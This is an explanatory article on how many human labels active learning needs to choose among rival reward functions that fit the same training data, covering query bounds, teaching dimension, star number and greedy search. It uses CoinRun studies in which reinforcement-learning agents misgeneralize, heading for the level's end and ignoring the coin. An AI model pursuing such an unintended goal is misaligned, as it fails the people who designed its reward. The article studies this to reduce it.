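# How many human labels it takes to choose among a few rival extensions of a learned reward

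## One training record and several rewards that fit it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, and a reward function scores the results of its actions. Engineers can write that function by hand or, when nobody knows how to write the goal down, have a program learn it from examples that people have labeled as deserving reward or not. The examples cover only some situations, and usually more than one rule fits all of them. Rules that agree on every example may still disagree about a new situation, and the obvious way to find out which rule people meant is to ask them. Active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner picks its own questions, includes theory on how many questions this takes. For a short list of rival rules, the number can be very small.

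### The coin and the end of the level

The usual illustration is CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles lie between them, some of them moving, and hitting one kills the character. The coin carries the only reward. A program generates each level from a numerical seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

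In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization like this, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation, but its behaviour seems to serve a different goal from the one that earned the reward.

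Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only ever moves or jumps to the right. The crude policy does this well because the coin often lies on the way. The agent's few extra points plausibly come from dodging monsters and lava. Its behaviour also suggests that it learned to go right rather than to get the coin. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

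The training record contained no errors, but it fit both R, a reward for getting the coin, and R′, a reward for reaching the right-hand end. Armstrong and colleagues express this formally as R = R′ on the training levels. The two functions differ only on the test levels.

Another possible reading is that the agent learned to seek out the tall wall beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. Yet the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. So one training run on one record left the agent with two different wrong readings of the goal.

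These agents learned a policy, a mapping from what is on the screen to the next move, but not a reward function. "Reach the end" is an observer's description of that policy. Choosing among interpretations of the training record first requires a separate reward function for each, and these functions must be able to score the same case differently.

### Splintering and extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong and his co-workers at the company Aligned AI use the term "model splintering" for cases like the moved coin. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) says it occurs when conditions change so much that a once valid concept stops being valid. For example, before the twentieth century people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain came along with it. Modern surgery broke that correlation, so a police robot using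 the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. When the concept is a goal or a reward, the researchers call this value splintering or reward splintering.

Concept extrapolation addresses this problem by carrying the concept over into the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. The first stage generates possible extensions, and the second chooses among them. Existing methods include both stages. ACE, the algorithm that Armstrong and colleagues applied to CoinRun, produced two candidate rewards and could leave the choice to a person. DivDis, an earlier method for classifiers, trains several rival predictors on one record before picking one. Human labels are used in the second stage, but the number needed depends on how many extensions the first stage generates.

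The length of that list is less fixed than the coin example suggests. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong describes a set of images in which a handwritten zero sits above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero would also distinguish the classes, and so would hundreds of other fragments. Unlabelled data narrows the list. If the new images show a zero above a one, the useful features are the top and bottom digits, which no longer match. If the new images splice the left half of one digit onto the right half of another, the useful features are the halves. Armstrong says that counting two features in such cases is a human judgement about which features matter. He also thinks that some old concepts can legitimately be extended in several ways.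 The everyday notion of temperature led both to the physicist's quantity and to the study of how warmth feels, and it is not obvious which of these a person should say the word really meant.

### Four rules for two features

A toy version of CoinRun, constructed for illustration, tracks only whether the character touched the coin and whether it reached the end of the level. That gives four possible outcomes, and the training record contains two. In some levels the character did both and got the reward, and in the others it did neither and got nothing.

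A candidate is a rule that marks each of the four outcomes as deserving reward or not, and that matches the record. The record fixes the mark for two outcomes and leaves the other two free, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 candidates, named "coin", "end", "both" and "either". In the table, 1 means the outcome deserves reward.

| Outcome | In the record? | coin | end | both | either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
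| Coin touched, end reached | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin touched, end not reached | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| End reached, coin not touched | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only four rules fit because the toy has only two features. If it had a third, such as whether the character touched the wall, and the record still showed only "all three" and "none", six of the eight possible outcomes would be open and 2⁶ = 64 rules would fit. With n features, the number of rules is 2 to the power (2ⁿ − 2), which has more than 300 digits when n is ten. That is too many to give a person. Any short list therefore depends on a decision about which features count and which combinations of them are worth considering, and that decision can leave out the right rule.

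### Why more of the same data cannot help

Suppose that somebody adds another million levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Every one of them ends in "both happened" or "neither happened", and all four rules predict the same label for each. Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. Take two candidates h₁ and h₂ and a new case x with label y. The odds between the candidates change as follows:

P(h₁ | x, y) / P(h₂ | x, y) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(y | x, h₁) / P(y | x, h₂)]

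If h₁ and h₂ give the same answer about x, the last fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many labels the person gives on such cases. This holds even if the person sometimes makes mistakes, as long as mistakes on x are equally likely under either candidate. A surprising label on a case where all four rules agree could cast doubt on all of them, but it could not favour one over another.

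When several rewards fit the training record equally well, a neural network's inductive bias breaks the tie. This bias is the tendency of an architecture and a training method to settle on some rules sooner than others. Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in their CoinRun and maze environments if that bias does not match what the designers intended. The level generator endlessly varied layout and difficulty, which made the agents skilful but did not teach them to pursue the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made them pursue it far more reliably. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to handle coins anywhere.

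The 2% figure is a poor guide to how many labels it takes to choose from an explicit list. Out of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000, and training a network can be a slow way to get rid of a bad rule. Langosco and colleagues used a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, although the corner had long stopped being a perfect predictor. Choosing from a list avoids this delay, because one level in which the character reaches the end without the coin, correctly labeled as deserving no reward, rules out both "end" and "either".

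### Labels and where to spend them

A label is a person's answer to one question about one case, such as whether an outcome deserves reward. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) defines label complexity as the number of times a learner requests a label. This number means little without a stated goal and confidence level, for instance an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of failure.

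The candidates that the answers so far have not ruled out form the surviving set, which the literature calls the version space. The disagreement region is the set of cases on which at least two surviving candidates imply different answers, and p is its share of all cases. The agreement region is the remaining cases, where all surviving candidates imply the same answer, which may be wrong. Candidates that differ only in scale, such as one that gives ten points for the coin and one that gives one point, count as the same candidate, because no yes-or-no question about an outcome separates them and the best behaviour is the same under both.

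The size of p depends on where the cases come from. It is zero on the toy's training levels. Suppose that after the coin moves, the character touches the coin without reaching the end in 5% of levels and reaches the end without touching the coin in 3%. Then p is 8%, and if levels are labeled at random, an average of 92 in every 100 labels go to levels on which the candidates agree. Labeling a level with the first kind of outcome rules out two candidates and reduces p to 3%.

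Realizability is the assumption that one of the candidates is exactly right. Dasgupta calls this the separable case in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. In the toy example, it means that the person wants one of the four rules in the table. If the person wants the coin only when no monster is harmed, the assumption fails, and asking more questions about coins and ends will not add the right rule to the list.

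A passive learner gets labels for randomly drawn cases. An active learner starts with a pool of unlabelled cases and uses earlier answers to choose which to ask about next. Dasgupta shows the difference with points on a line, where points at or above an unknown threshold w have the label 1 and points below it have the label 0. A passive learner needs about 1/ε random labels to get its error down to ε. The gap between the highest point known to be 0 and the lowest point known to be 1 is called the disagreement region. Once it holds only a share ε of the cases, a random point lands in it about once in 1/ε draws, and labels outside it add no information about w. The active learner collects about 1/ε unlabelled points, sorts them and asks for the label of the middle one. The answer settles the labels of half the points, and the learner repeats this on the other half. This binary search takes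 about log₂(1/ε) labels. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the count as log₂(m) + 1 requests to match a passive learner with m labels, so 11 requests match 1,024 passive labels.

Savings on this scale are not guaranteed, even under realizability. Dasgupta considers points on a circle instead of a line, with straight lines as the candidate boundaries. He finds that for some targets every active learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, which is no better than random sampling. According to Zhu, exponential savings typically occur only when the class of rules is fairly simple and the noise is favourable.

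The four rules in the toy example do not lie along a line that could be searched, but they disagree on only two kinds of outcome. A person's answers about those two would determine how the reward extends to every future level, which another million training levels could not do. Why might a few labels be enough, and under what conditions?

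## Turning the candidates into questions a person can answer

The theory behind small label counts covers hypotheses that give a yes or no for each case, but a reward function returns a number. So the first step is to work out which answer each candidate predicts for each question a person might be asked.

### From scores to predictions

CoinRun needs almost no conversion, because Armstrong and colleagues define the true reward as 1 when the agent first gets the coin and 0 otherwise. A reward that a neural network has learned is less tidy, and might score one image at 0.7 and another at 0.4. A cut-off c turns the score R(x) of a case x into a prediction h(x):

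h(x) = 1 if R(x) ≥ c, and h(x) = 0 otherwise

Each candidate needs its own cut-off, since one may give scores from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100. A sensible cut-off lies between the candidate's highest score for an unrewarded training example and its lowest score for a rewarded one. If those two scores are 0.1 and 0.9, a new case that scores 0.5 makes a poor question, because the candidate makes no clear prediction that a person's answer could contradict.

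Some researchers avoid the conversion by training the reward as a classifier. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), a person labels whether a state the robot has already observed is a success, and the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability of success. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the categories good, neutral and unsafe, and assigns a fixed reward to each. A third category helps when candidates differ on how bad a failure is. If one candidate gives −10 for falling into lava and another gives 0, both predict that a person will answer no to "Does this deserve reward?", so separating them takes a question about safety.

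### What each form of question can separate

The question "Does this outcome deserve reward?" separates any two candidates that make different predictions about the outcome. If the question is instead "Which of these two outcomes is better?", each candidate predicts the outcome it scores higher, or "no difference" if the scores are equal.

Comparisons cannot detect some differences between rewards. For example, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which side of a comparison has the higher reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no number of error-free comparisons can detect a positive rescaling. This is harmless here because candidates that differ only in scale count as one candidate.

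An agent can make the wrong choice if the labels don't capture the size of the gaps between outcomes. Take three outcomes A, B and C, worth 1, 0.9 and 0 under one candidate and 1, 0.1 and 0 under another. Both candidates rank A above B and B above C, so no comparison of two outcomes separates them. But an even chance of A or C is worth 0.5 under both, so an agent that can have B for certain should take it under the first candidate and gamble under the second. To separate these two candidates, a person has to compare B with the gamble.

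Oddly, noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. In a common model of human error, a person picks outcome 2 over outcome 1 with probability

exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

where G is an outcome's total reward and β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. If β is 1, a gap of one point earns the better outcome 73% of the choices, and a gap of ten points earns it more than 99.9%. The frequencies therefore reveal the scale. However, as Skalse and colleagues point out, this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. It is no help to somebody who hopes to ask a handful of questions.

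An added constant is a more practical worry. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), two rewards that differ by a constant produce identical preferences if people compare summed reward, but they can have different best policies when episodes vary in length. A CoinRun level lasts at most 1,000 steps. Adding 0.01 per step to the coin reward raises the total for any 50-step clip by 0.5, so comparisons between two such clips stay the same. But an agent can now earn 10 points by staying alive for the whole level, compared with 1 for the coin.

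In the third form, a person sees two images and chooses the one with high reward. Armstrong and colleagues describe this for ACE's two candidates, one for the end of the level and one for the coin. Each image scores highly under a different candidate, so the person's choice gives one bit of information, which selects a reward. This only works if each image also scores low under the other candidate. A picture of the character touching a coin at the end of the level would score highly under both.

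### The table of candidates against questions

The predictions for the four rules in the toy example are below. "Coin only" means the character touched the coin without reaching the end, and "end only" means the character reached the end without touching the coin.

| Candidate | Does "coin only" deserve reward? | Does "end only" deserve reward? | Which is better, "coin only" or "end only"? | Which is better, "coin only" or neither? |
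|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin | yes | no | coin only | coin only |
| end | no | yes | end only | no difference |
| both | no | no | no difference | no difference |
| either | yes | yes | no difference | coin only |

The table leaves out questions about outcomes in the training record because all the candidates predict the same answers to them. The two informative cases are "coin only" and "end only". Each splits the candidates in half, and no two candidates predict the same pair of answers.

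Comparing the two cases with each other works less well, because they have the same value under "both" and under "either". A person who wants one of those rules and can't answer "no difference" has to pick at random, and the answer will look like evidence for "coin" or "end". Comparing "coin only" with an outcome of known value, such as one where neither thing happened, is equivalent to asking the yes-or-no question, as long as "no difference" is an allowed answer.

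The image question has the same weakness as the direct comparison. "Both" rewards only an outcome that all four rules reward, so no image can represent "both" alone. The image question works for a list of two, like ACE's, but not for this list of four.

A question can also name the feature people should focus on. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a simulated robot arm carrying a coffee cup. Earlier demonstrations had left some feature unclear, such as how far to stay from a person. The robot offered two trajectories to compare and named the unclear feature. If people attend only to that feature, comparing two trajectories that match on it yields no information. In a study with 12 participants, naming the feature significantly improved the learned reward. But in simulations with one unclear feature, performance peaked after a few such questions and then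 fell, because the answers contained nothing about how to balance that feature against the others.

Merker and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. For such rewards, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses comparisons to shrink a region of possible weights. This takes on the order of n log κ comparisons, where κ depends on the desired tolerance. "Both" and "either" are not weighted sums, because the value of the coin depends on whether the character also reaches the end. Someone who wants "both" could not sensibly answer a question about the coin alone.

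### Picking cases from a pool

Filling in the table takes computing time but no human labels, because a program runs every candidate on every case in the pool. The program can then discard the cases on which all candidates agree and look among the rest for one that splits the candidates evenly. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), where the candidates are logical formulas describing a task, applies this idea by choosing the question whose answer is hardest to predict from the current model.

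*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, the method for classifiers. For each case, DivDis adds up the differences between the predictions of every pair of candidates, then sends the m cases with the largest totals to a person. That works for two candidates, because any case on which they disagree separates them. With the four rules, "coin only" and "end only" levels have equal totals, so all m cases could be "coin only" levels. The first label would then rule out two candidates, and the rest would only rule out the same two. It is safer to group cases that produce identical columns, or to recompute the totals after each answer.

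Rows can be identical too. Lee and colleagues treat two functions f and g as equivalent on an unlabelled dataset D if

f(x) = g(x) for every x in D

and keep one entry for each group of equivalent functions. The saving can be enormous. If the toy had a third feature but the pool contained only two kinds of outcome that the record lacks, the 64 possible rules would merge into four groups of 16. Ten features would still give four groups.

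The drawback is that two candidates now count as different only if they disagree on a case in the pool. Suppose the pool contains "coin only" levels but no "end only" levels. Then the program merges "coin" with "either" and "end" with "both". A person says that "coin only" deserves reward, and the program keeps "either" to represent the winning group. In later levels the agent gets reward for running past the coin to the end. The questions were meant to prevent this failure, but no answer about a case in that pool could have exposed it.

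Skalse and colleagues provide a test for when merging is safe. Two rewards that produce the same data are interchangeable for a given use if they also produce the same result there, such as the same best policy. So candidates can safely be merged if they differ only on cases that never arise and that no agent would seek out. Agreement on the pool isn't enough to show this, particularly if the pool is narrow. ACE's pool came from 50 test levels in which the agent moved mainly right, and only the first 50 time steps were saved. Anything that happens only later in a level, or after turning back, would be missing.

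A poor pool can also spoil the list of candidates before anyone is asked a question, because methods like DivDis use the pool to make their candidates differ. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on images that pair a handwritten 0 or 1 with a car or a truck. DivDis did best when the digit and the vehicle implied the same label in half of the unlabelled images. D-BAT, which pushes its second predictor to contradict the first everywhere, did best when the two implied different labels in every unlabelled image. Accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower with other mixes, and it approached chance as the two came to imply the same label in every image. These results assume a perfect choice from each list, so using more labels to choose would not have recovered the loss.

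### Constructing a case

If the pool has no case that separates two candidates, someone can build one. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with a runaway train and two moral rules, one that minimizes harm and one that forbids diverting the train onto a person. The rules disagree only when the other track has people on it, but fewer than the current track. Such cases are rare in ordinary data.

Their method, ReQueST, searches for a hypothetical trajectory τ that maximizes

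J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J(τ) measures how useful the trajectory would be as a question, for instance by how much several reward models disagree about it, and p(τ) is its probability under a learned model of the environment. With λ at zero, the search can produce trajectories that a person can't make sense of. A large λ keeps the trajectories realistic but may exclude the interesting ones. In a navigation task, the method learned to recognize every unsafe state, while the comparison methods learned to recognize none and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, the labels came from simulated users, who don't find strange cases harder to judge, though real people may.

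Constructed cases can also show that a learned reward differs from the intended one. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that closely matched the true one on a small grid world's own transitions. Handcrafted transitions helped to show that it worked differently. The true reward was positive when no goal block was visible, while the learned one was negative when goal blocks were present.

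A compromise between waiting for a case and inventing one from scratch is to generate many cases at random and choose questions from them. Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 simulated arm movements from random start and end positions, bent them at random, and drew their questions from that set. They showed people the movements only in simulation because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would be unsafe, and filtering out the dangerous ones would have left only acceptable behaviour to judge.

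### How much construction saves

For some infinite classes of hypotheses, a learner needs far fewer labels if it can construct its own questions. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) considers halfspaces in two dimensions, where a straight line separates the points labeled yes from those labeled no. To reach error ε, a learner restricted to a pool needs on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case, while one that can ask about any point needs on the order of log(1/ε). Ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 labels versus about 7 at an error of 0.1%.

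Choosing questions from the pool runs into the difficulty that Dasgupta found with points on a circle. If the pool lies along a convex curve, a line can cut off any single point, so the learner may have to check them one by one. Asking about points away from the curve avoids this. Wang and Dughmi choose axes that leave a fixed share of the unsettled points in every quadrant, and show that a constant number of constructed questions settles the labels of a fixed share of those points. Repeating the step settles the whole pool with a number of questions that grows logarithmically with its size. The result assumes correct answers and a target that is exactly a halfspace. It also doesn't extend to every class. If the yes cases form an interval on a line, the interval can be tiny and lie anywhere, so constructed questions barely reduce the number of labels needed.

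Questions about whole regions can achieve a similar saving. In *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024) let the learner ask whether every case in a region has a given label. Two lines can divide any n points in the plane into four regions with about a quarter of the points in each, and the unknown boundary misses at least one region. At most eight questions find such a region and label all its points, so labeling the whole pool takes on the order of log n questions, while asking for one label at a time can take on the order of n. The CoinRun equivalent would be "Does every level in which the character touches the coin deserve reward?" This is still a yes-or-no question, but the person has to think through many cases to answer it.

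There is much less to gain when the list of candidates is short. Wang and Dughmi note that a finite number of questions always identifies the right member of a finite class exactly, so there is no need to keep shrinking ε. If the pool separates all K candidates and the answers are correct, each well-chosen question rules out at least one candidate, so K − 1 questions are enough. Four candidates therefore need at most three questions, and with the toy's pool they need only two.

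Longer lists can still benefit from cases outside the pool. One family of examples in Wang and Dughmi's paper includes a class of 24 candidates, each of which gives a yes on exactly one of 24 pool cases. A no rules out only one candidate, so finding the right one could take 23 questions from the pool. Asking about cases outside the pool on which several candidates give a yes reduces that to six.

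With only a few candidates, the main reason to construct a case is that two of them have identical rows in the table but could differ in a way that matters later. This is easy in CoinRun. If the pool has no "end only" level, a designer can put the coin on a side platform, let the character run past it to the wall, and ask whether that deserves reward.

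## The count when one candidate is right and every answer is correct

Once a program has filled in the table of candidates against questions, the number of yes-or-no labels needed to be certain which candidate is right depends on how the table's columns divide the candidates. This count assumes that one of the K candidates is exactly right, that the person never answers wrongly, and that for any two candidates the pool contains a case on which they differ.

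### Two limits

A person who answers m yes-or-no questions can give 2ᵐ different sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one final choice. If there are fewer sequences than candidates, at least two candidates produce the same sequence, and the choice must be wrong for one of them. So a strategy that always finds the right candidate needs

2ᵐ ≥ K, which means m ≥ log₂ K,

rounded up to a whole number. Choosing each question in the light of earlier answers doesn't get around this, because there are still at most 2ᵐ sequences. A third possible answer, such as "no difference" in a comparison, does help, since the condition becomes 3ᵐ ≥ K.

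The upper limit is K − 1, because a question on which two survivors differ always rules out at least one of them.

| Candidates (K) | No strategy can guarantee fewer than | Always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 16 | 4 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 999 |

### Halving the list

A learner reaches the lower limit if every question splits the surviving set in half. In the toy example, it first asks whether "coin only" deserves reward. A yes leaves "coin" and "either", and a no leaves "end" and "both". Either way, the two surviving candidates differ on "end only", so asking about that second decides between them. Someone who wants the coin answers yes and then no, and someone who wants both things to happen answers no twice.

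If the person may answer "no difference", starting with a comparison of "coin only" and "end only" lowers the average to 1.5 questions when all four rules are equally likely. Picking a winner identifies the rule as "coin" or "end". An answer of "no difference" leaves "both" and "either", which take a second question to separate, so the worst case is still two questions.

These perfect splits save no labels over asking about every open outcome. The training record leaves two outcomes open, and the learner asks about both. With three features, six outcomes are open and 64 rules are possible, and since log₂ 64 = 6, halving again takes one question per open outcome. With ten features it takes 1,022 questions. Halving saves labels only if the list leaves out most of the possible combinations.

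The learner does save labels when the candidates form an ordered list. Suppose that 16 candidates all reward getting near the coin but differ in how near the character must get, from touching it to coming within 15 steps. The pool then has 15 informative kinds of case, one for each closest approach from 1 step to 15. The learner first asks about a character whose closest approach was 8 steps. A yes leaves the eight candidates that accept that distance, and a no leaves the eight stricter ones. Three more questions, each halving the remaining candidates, find the right one.

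This only works if the learner sees each answer before it asks the next question. If it has to send all its questions at once, for example on a form, it needs all 15, because neighbouring candidates in the order differ on only one kind of case. Choosing among the four rules takes no more questions on a form, because the second question is the same whatever the first answer is.

### A list that resists halving

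Another list of 16 candidates needs 15 questions even when the learner sees every answer. One candidate is the plain coin rule. Each of the other 15 adds one exception for a feature absent from the training levels, so one rewards the coin except on ice, another rewards it except in the dark, and so on. In every level in the pool, the character gets the coin and exactly one of these features is present. On the icy level, 15 candidates predict yes and one predicts no, and every other level splits the list the same way.

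A person who wants the plain rule answers yes each time, and each yes rules out one candidate. The learner can't skip the icy level, because "except on ice" would then remain a candidate. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004) uses the same structure in its result about points on a circle, where one boundary labels all m points negative and m others each label one point positive.

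If all 16 candidates are equally likely, going through the levels one by one takes about 8.4 questions on average, because the search ends at the first no. But the plain rule, arguably the most likely of the 16, always takes 15. The average falls much further below the maximum in the circle example, where a line can label the points in m(m − 1) + 2 ways and only a small minority of these are one-exception boundaries. Dasgupta shows that, averaged over all these labelings, the number of labels needed is only on the order of log m.

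Constructed levels can also reduce the count for the coin list from 15 to the minimum of four. We can number the exceptions from 1 to 15 in four-digit binary and build one level for each digit, containing every feature whose number has a 1 in that place. A person who wants the coin except on ice will say no to exactly the levels that contain ice, so the four answers identify the exception's number. Four yeses mean the plain rule. However, each level combines eight unfamiliar features, which may make it hard to judge.

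### Teaching dimension and star number

The teaching dimension of a candidate is the smallest number of labeled cases that a teacher who knows the right answer needs to rule out all the others. A teacher who can choose only from the single-feature levels needs one label for "except on ice" and 15 for the plain rule. A learner that doesn't know the answer needs at least as many labels as the teacher, because the teacher could use any set of labels that makes the learner certain. So the largest teaching dimension on the list is a lower limit on the number of questions, as is log₂ K.

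The extended teaching dimension gives a stronger lower bound. It is the number of labels needed to leave at most one candidate consistent with the answers, even when the pattern of answers matches no candidate. Bshouty (2018), in *On Polynomial time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree*, credits Moshkov with proving that every questioning strategy needs at least this many labels in the worst case.

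Even when a teacher can identify the right candidate with a few labels, a learner may need more questions to find it. In the list of distances, a teacher can single out "within 5 steps" with two labels, a yes at 5 steps and a no at 6. The learner needs four questions because it doesn't know in advance which distances to ask about.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduced the star number, which describes the worst case for a whole class of candidates. It is the largest s for which there are cases x₁, …, xₛ and candidates h₀, h₁, …, hₛ such that each hᵢ after h₀ differs from h₀ on xᵢ and on none of the other chosen cases. The list of exceptions has a star number of 15, with the plain rule as h₀. The four rules have a star number of 2, with "both" as h₀, because "coin" differs from it only on "coin only" and "end" differs from it only on "end only". A star with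 s cases uses s + 1 candidates, so a list of K candidates can't have a star number above K − 1.

Infinite classes have no such limit. Thresholds on a line have a star number of 2, but intervals have an infinite one because they can be arbitrarily short and lie anywhere. If the line runs from 0 to 1 and every interval must be at least w long, the star number is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2, so a minimum length of 0.1 gives a star number between 20 and 22. Hanneke and Yang prove that when one candidate is exactly right, reaching error ε takes at least on the order of min(s, 1/ε) labels and at most on the order of s log(1/ε), where s is the star number. They also show that almost all the complexity measures in earlier work on active learning equal the star number in their worst case.

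That worst case is taken over all pools, and a real pool may need far fewer questions. The star number of the exceptions list stays at 15 even if the pool contains the four combined levels, which make four questions enough. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives an example that shows how many extra questions a learner can ask by ignoring this. It has N candidates and two blocks of cases. The first block has N cases, and each candidate says yes to a different one. The second has log₂ N cases, and each candidate's answers to them spell out its number in binary. A learner that asks about the second block needs log₂ N questions.

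Disagreement-based methods need many more labels here. They request labels for random cases in the disagreement region, which at the start includes every case in both blocks. With N = 1,024, only 10 of the 1,034 cases are in the coded block, so such a method asks around a hundred questions before it reaches one. Most of those questions rule out only one candidate each. Price and Zhou give a lower bound of N/log N, up to a constant factor, on the number of nearly random questions, and they include Hanneke and Yang's method among those affected. These methods would be close to the best possible if the pool lacked the coded cases, but the learner can see that it contains them.

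For a list of rewards, this means scoring a case by how it splits the candidates, not just by whether any of them disagree.

### When an even split always exists

Generalized binary search is the halving strategy for lists without a natural order. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, writes a yes as +1 and a no as −1, adds up the surviving candidates' predictions for each case, and asks about a case whose total is closest to zero. He gives two conditions under which this takes on the order of log K questions.

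The first condition depends on sorting the cases into groups, so that each candidate's answer stays the same within a group. Two groups are k-neighbours if at most k candidates answer them differently. The condition holds if, for some small k, a chain of k-neighbours connects any two groups.

The second condition concerns a number called the coherence parameter:

c* = min over P of max over h of |Σ h(A) P(A)|

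Here h(A) is candidate h's answer on group A, and P gives the probability of each group. If c* is close to zero, cases can be drawn at random so that every candidate's answer is yes about half the time.

Together the conditions nearly always guarantee a question that splits the surviving candidates fairly evenly. Suppose every case split them lopsidedly. Because c* is small, the majority answer can't be the same for every case, so most survivors give yes for some case and most give no for another. At most k candidates change their answer at each step along the chain between those two cases, so the number of yes answers minus the number of no answers must come close to zero somewhere in between. The argument fails only when so few candidates survive that k of them are a large share.

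The resulting limit on the number of questions is log K / log(1/λ), rounded up, with

λ = max{(1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2)}

In the list of distances, one step changes one candidate's answer, so k = 1. Every candidate answers yes to touching the coin and no to staying more than 15 steps away, so giving each of these cases a probability of one half makes c* = 0. Then λ is 2/3, and the limit is seven questions for 16 candidates, although four are enough. For 1,000 candidates, the limit is 18 questions, although 10 are enough. The guarantee is useful for a long list, but for a short one it can be higher than K − 1, which is enough for any list of K candidates. For the four rules, k is 2 and the limit is five questions, although three are enough. Nowak notes that his constant isn't necessarily the best obtainable.

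The list of exceptions fails one condition or the other. If the character gets the coin in every level in the pool, the plain rule's answer is always yes, so c* is 1 and the theorem gives no limit. Adding a level in which the character misses the coin lowers c* to 1/29. But moving from any other level to that one changes at least 15 of the 16 answers, so k is 15 and the limit is 46 questions.

### The greedy rule and its guarantee

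A learner can also ask whichever question splits the remaining candidates most evenly, without checking any conditions. This rule is called greedy because the learner looks only one question ahead. In Dasgupta's version, each candidate h has a weight π(h), and the learner asks about the case that splits the remaining weight most evenly. When all the weights are equal, this is generalized binary search.

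The guarantee compares the greedy rule with the best possible strategy for the same list and pool. As Price and Zhou put it, if some strategy can find the right candidate with m questions, the greedy rule finds it with on the order of m log K. The reason is that the list must contain a reasonably good question at every stage. Suppose that s candidates survive and that no case has more than a share r of them on its smaller side. Now run the best strategy and imagine that the person always gives the majority's answer. Each question rules out at most rs candidates, so after m questions at least s − mrs remain. The strategy is supposed to leave only one, which means that

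r ≥ (1 − 1/s)/m

If four questions are enough for the whole list and many candidates survive, some question rules out at least nearly a quarter of them whichever way the person answers. The greedy rule picks that question or a better one. If m questions are enough for the whole list, removing a share of about 1/m at a time reduces K candidates to one after on the order of m log K questions.

Dasgupta's theorem bounds the average number of questions the greedy rule needs when targets are drawn according to π. If the best strategy averages Q* questions, the greedy rule averages at most 4Q* ln(1/π_min), where π_min is the smallest weight. With equal weights on K candidates, the factor is 4 ln K. For 1,000 candidates and a best average of 10 questions, the bound is about 276. For the four rules it is about 11, although asking about the two open outcomes, in either order, takes only two questions.

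The weights are only used for averaging, so they don't have to be true. If the learner carries on until one candidate is left, bad weights can add questions but can't lead to the wrong choice. The weights do need to be real probabilities if the learner stops early and picks one of the survivors because those with most of the weight agree on nearly everything.

Greedy rules aren't optimal, though papers often described them that way before this analysis. A question can be worth asking because of the questions it makes possible later. For example, the candidates might form several clusters, each easy to search by halving. Finding the right cluster first may take fewer questions overall, even if another question would shrink the list faster at first. Dasgupta builds equally weighted lists of this type on which the greedy rule is worse than the best strategy by a factor on the order of log K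 / log log K. That lower bound is smaller than the log K guarantee, and *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) studies the gap for equal weights.

The greedy rule can do even worse when the candidates have unequal weights. One of Dasgupta's constructions has 2n + 1 candidates, with weights from 1/2 down to 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The best strategy averages fewer than three questions, while the greedy rule averages at least n/2, which is ten for 41 candidates. So the greedy rule may ask far more questions than necessary when far-fetched candidates are given very small weights.

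DivDis ranks cases by how much each pair of candidates disagrees. If predictions are plain yes or no, it chooses its first case the same way as the greedy rule. When *a* candidates predict yes for a case and *b* predict no, *a* × *b* pairs disagree, and this product is largest when the split is most even. DivDis keeps matching the greedy rule only if the program recomputes the totals after each answer.

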